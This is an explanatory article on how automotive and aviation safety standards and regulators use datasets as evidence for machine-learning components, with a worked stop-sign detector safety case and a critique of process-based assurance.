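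## How safety standards use datasets as evidence

Safety standards set out the work manufacturers should do and the evidence they should collect before a product reaches the public. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers list these hazards, rate the risk of each from A (lowest) to D (highest), and write safety goals to counter them. They break each goal down into requirements for the software. The rating determines how rigorous the design and testing must be.

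The standard relies mainly on rigorous development rather than on measuring the software's error rate. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, its principle is that enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Much of this rigour consists of the V-model's checks against complete requirements, but the makers of a pedestrian detector can't provide such requirements.

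### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and Czarnecki used a simple score to estimate that about half of the recommended verification and testing methods no longer apply without a specification. The standard lists 83 software methods, including rules for writing code, inspections and ways of deriving tests from requirements. For the verification and testing methods, they judged whether engineers could still use each one, and calculated a score for each risk level a:

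S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a).

Both sums run over all methods m of one type. R is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that risk level and 1 if it recommends it. C is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the standard highly recommends two methods and recommends two more. If one method from each pair still applies, the score is (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. The table shows the averages over the four risk levels.

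| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the program | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people can't understand the program | 0.26 | 0.97 |

In the first situation, an engineer reading the program could still notice bad logic, because everybody knows what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can't do this with a neural network, which usually has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki scored the problems separately, but their figures imply that if a method must work despite both, its score is at most 0.26 for verification and between 0.49 and 0.52 for testing.

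The scores depend on two researchers' judgements and reflect how strongly the standard recommends the remaining methods, not how many faults those methods would find. A method can also remain usable but lose its value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give the example of structural coverage in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Testers of ordinary software check that their tests exercise every part of the program. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

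### Hazards without a malfunction

If annotators never marked wheelchair users as pedestrians, a detector that ignores them is doing what its developers trained it to do, so it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which engineers call problems with the "safety of the intended functionality". They can arise from the limits of sensors and algorithms or from foreseeable misuse.

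Salay and Czarnecki describe the draft standard as it stood in 2018. It suggested classes of limitation for engineers to use in constructing dangerous scenarios, and techniques for testing the whole vehicle, including on the road. But it set no requirements for developing the software itself. Engineers who followed it would look for more kinds of hazard but would still have nothing to check the detector against.

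ISO/PAS 8800 deals more directly with AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm propose a way to apply it to datasets. They divide a dataset's life into collection, annotation, curation and maintenance. Engineers analyse how faults in the data could lead to a hazard, write requirements to prevent those faults, and check the dataset against them. The researchers think existing standards give only high-level guidance, so they add measurable targets that an assessor can trace to a safety requirement.

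Some common dataset requirements concern the labels, such as a minimum number of different traffic signs, or a rule that labels record whether an object is partly hidden. Others concern where and when the driving takes place, such as the distance driven in each country and the share of driving at night. Developers can plan routes that meet as many of these requirements as possible with the least driving.

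Such targets are useful in a contract because both sides can count how many night images a supplier has delivered. But engineers still have to decide how many are enough, and a supplier can meet every target with mislabelled images.

### From a missed stop sign to a test result

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method for writing a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template that links claims to evidence and leaves space for assumptions and justifications.

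Their worked example is a camera system that detects stop signs, with numbers chosen for illustration. If the car misses a sign, it may drive into a junction and hit another vehicle. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many frames show each one, and how far the car needs to stop. This leads to three requirements for the detector:

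- It must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a sign where there is none must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds. At 30 frames a second, the detector has 180 frames in which to find the sign. Missing it in nine of them still meets the 95% requirement and is probably harmless. But if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame also reaches 95%. The limit on false reports is also weak by itself, since an error rate just under 1% allows a false report about every three seconds. The car is safe only if the software that receives these reports combines them sensibly.

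The engineers next translate the requirements into a form that suits machine learning. In the example, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs must be at least 0.90, or 90 on the scale used for the benchmarks above. It must stay at or above that level as rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and objects in front of it vary within stated ranges.

This translation loses part of the original requirement. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90. It therefore meets the new requirement but falls short of the 95% that the engineers derived from the hazard. Paterson and colleagues do say that engineers must show that the chosen threshold satisfies the original requirements, and 0.90 would fail this check. Later in their example, they compare trained networks directly on missed and false signs, which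 is safer.

The data requirements follow from the same analysis. Images must resemble those from the car's camera and show signs used on British roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. All types of sign must appear equally often, and every feasible combination of the listed conditions must occur. The six conditions have three or four settings each, which gives 1,728 combinations before the engineers exclude the infeasible ones.

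The table follows the argument from the hazard to the test and marks where it depends on judgement.

| Step | What the engineers do in the example | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Limit missed signs per 1,000 miles | Which driver to use for comparison |
| Detector requirement | Demand 95% of frames within 80 metres | Top speed, worst braking, and how later software combines frames |
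| Network requirement | Demand an mAP of 0.90 | Whether this score guarantees the detector requirement |
| Range of conditions | List six conditions, such as four levels of fog | Which conditions matter and how far they vary |
| Relevance of the data | Use a different but comparable camera, and remove German signs that Britain doesn't use | Whether the cameras and streets are similar enough |
| Accuracy of the labels | Train annotators and check random samples | Where the hidden edges of a sign lie, and how many checks are enough |
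| Balance of the data | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and drop surplus speed signs | Which signs can share a class |
| Completeness of the data | Add synthetic images of heavy rain | Which combinations can occur, and whether the rain is realistic |
| Test in fog | Find the level of artificial fog at which the mAP falls below 0.90 | Whether real fog will stay below that level |

Every step involves some judgement. The parts that don't are calculations, such as counting the images for each condition or working out the mAP.

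In the fog test, engineers add more and more artificial fog to the images until the network no longer meets its requirement, which happens at a level of 0.5 in the illustration. They can then argue that the network is robust if fog on the road never exceeds this level. But 0.5 is a software setting, so the argument depends on someone's judgement of what it means in metres of visibility. The network is meant to be no worse in fog than a highly competent driver, so engineers would also have to measure how well drivers see signs in fog.

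Paterson and colleagues recommend keeping the data for this final verification away from the developers and collecting it with an "adversarial mindset", so that difficult but realistic cases appear more often than they do in use. The test result therefore does not estimate the error rate on the road.

The same kind of argument can apply to medical imaging. Paterson and colleagues point out that developers in this field have to define an acceptable balance between missed conditions and false alarms. A safety case for a cancer detector would also have to justify its reference standard, because radiologists' measured sensitivity depends on the length of follow-up. A developer could make a requirement such as "at least as sensitive as radiologists" much easier or harder to meet by changing the follow-up period.

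### What EASA asks about data

Existing standards for aircraft software have much the same difficulty as ISO 26262. They require engineers to trace code to written requirements, but as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore extends the usual process with "learning assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in how a system learns from data. Engineers picture it as a second V below the V-model, and the two together form a W.

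The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists objectives that a company applying for approval should meet for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Several concern the labels. The applicant writes, refines and reviews the annotation rules. It may pay another company to do the labelling, but has to decide what quality the supplier must achieve. It also has to look for errors, including annotation mistakes and differences between the cameras used in development and in operation. The stop-sign engineers, who used a different camera, would have to address that difference.

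The applicant must divide the data into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related systems, no data point in the test set may also appear in either of the other two. This rule is easy to check, but it allows neighbouring video frames that show nearly the same scene to be split between the test set and another set. EASA also expects applicants to set their own independence requirements, which could forbid using the same flight in the test set and another set. It warns that developers who change the data or the training after seeing the test results may need a new test set.

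To check completeness, engineers can divide the operating conditions into cells, such as ranges of altitude and time of day, and count the images in each. To check representativeness, they can use statistical tests to compare the distribution of simple quantities in the dataset, such as brightness, with the distribution expected in use. EASA accepts that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds. Its research project found that experts usually still have to judge completeness.

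One objective comes closer to limiting the risk. Applicants should provide a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate in development and in operation. A classical bound of this kind, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of training examples. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs that networks of this type can label in every possible way. If d is one million and n is ten million, the bound is 55 percentage points, which is useless for a safety argument. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples.

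EASA concedes that bounds for large networks are often too loose unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggests instead a bound that is calculated from a large test set and doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### Draft rules in Europe and a first case in America

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). EASA describes the proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the section that contains Article 10 on data quality. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. The Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the Act must be applied consistently with existing aviation safety rules.

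The proposal was still unfinished in September 2026. EASA had yet to respond to the comments on it and planned a second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to more autonomous systems, including some that operate with no human user present.

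The aviation industry is writing a standard to go with these rules. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on it since 2019 under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee wants authorities to accept the standard as a way for manufacturers to show that they comply with the law. EASA's proposal already refers to the draft.

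In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the draft received extensive comments and gives the third quarter of 2026 as the new target.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins system that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins submitted a description of the network, the conditions in which it should work, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved this way of showing compliance. The FAA and Collins had chosen the project partly because the system only gives advice, so a mistake should do little harm.

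The case is also easier than pedestrian detection because the Collins network replaces an algorithm that needs more computing power. If that algorithm can calculate the right answer for any test input, engineers can check the network's outputs against it, as they did with the collision-avoidance networks. The approval is a useful precedent for networks that replace a known calculation, but it gives little guidance on networks whose right answers come from annotators.

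### Who decides what is correct

The table compares four of these approaches. The entries for ISO/PAS 8800 describe the framework that Abbaspour and colleagues built around it.

| Approach | Who sets the reference label | What counts as enough data | Evidence beyond a test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Nobody, because written requirements define correct behaviour | No dataset criterion | Hazard analysis, design checks and tests that engineers can trace to requirements |
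| ISO/PAS 8800 | Annotators and labelling models, with people checking difficult cases | Measurable targets derived from a safety analysis | Links from safety requirements to the data, and maintenance of the dataset |
| AMLAS | Trained annotators who follow the developer's data requirements | Every feasible combination of the conditions that experts list | A written safety argument, a record of development decisions, and separate verification |
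| EASA's concept paper | Annotators who follow the applicant's rules | Expert review against the intended operating conditions | Traceable data, an independent test set, and tests of stability and robustness |

In AMLAS and the EASA guidance, the developer is responsible for the rules that define a correct label. An authority can question these rules, and EASA suggests asking applicants how they selected and labelled their data. But if the rules leave wheelchair users out of the class "pedestrian", annotators can follow them perfectly and the dataset can pass every accuracy check. Somebody has to notice that the rules are wrong, and the best time to do so is when engineers derive the data requirements from the hazards.

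### Does a good process limit the risk?

Supporters of these methods can point out that ordinary software has no measured error rate either. Engineers trust it largely because of how its makers developed it, which is the principle behind ISO 26262. Paterson and colleagues add that safety cases proved the best approach when ordinary software was new to safety-related uses. On this view, careful work on the data removes many faults before release, and monitoring in operation catches many of the rest. EASA's suggested questions for applicants include how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

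The comparison with ordinary software is weaker than it looks, because much of the rigour there comes from checking the program against a specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that with only a training set, it isn't clear how engineers can assure anyone that the hazards are always under control. Records of trained annotators, separate datasets and reviewed decisions show that the developers took care, but not whether the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand or one in a million.

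Monitoring closes only part of this gap. A monitor can alert the car to an image unlike any in the training data, but an image of a wheelchair user on an ordinary street may not differ enough to trigger an alert. Monitoring a whole fleet can reveal such failures over time, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

The critics are right that a good process can't replace a bound on the error rate, but a written argument does let outsiders find particular mistakes. Readers can see the mismatch between an mAP of 0.90 and the required 95% only because the stop-sign example sets out both requirements and the step between them. A test report that gave just the network's score would have hidden it. Readers still can't tell from a written argument how many mistakes are left.

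Regulators' decisions reflect this limit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications in which no learned component needs either of the two highest levels of software and hardware assurance. These levels apply to functions where a failure would do the most harm. Developers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA is due to review the restriction as assurance methods improve. The FAA likewise wants to start with less critical functions and expand as confidence grows.
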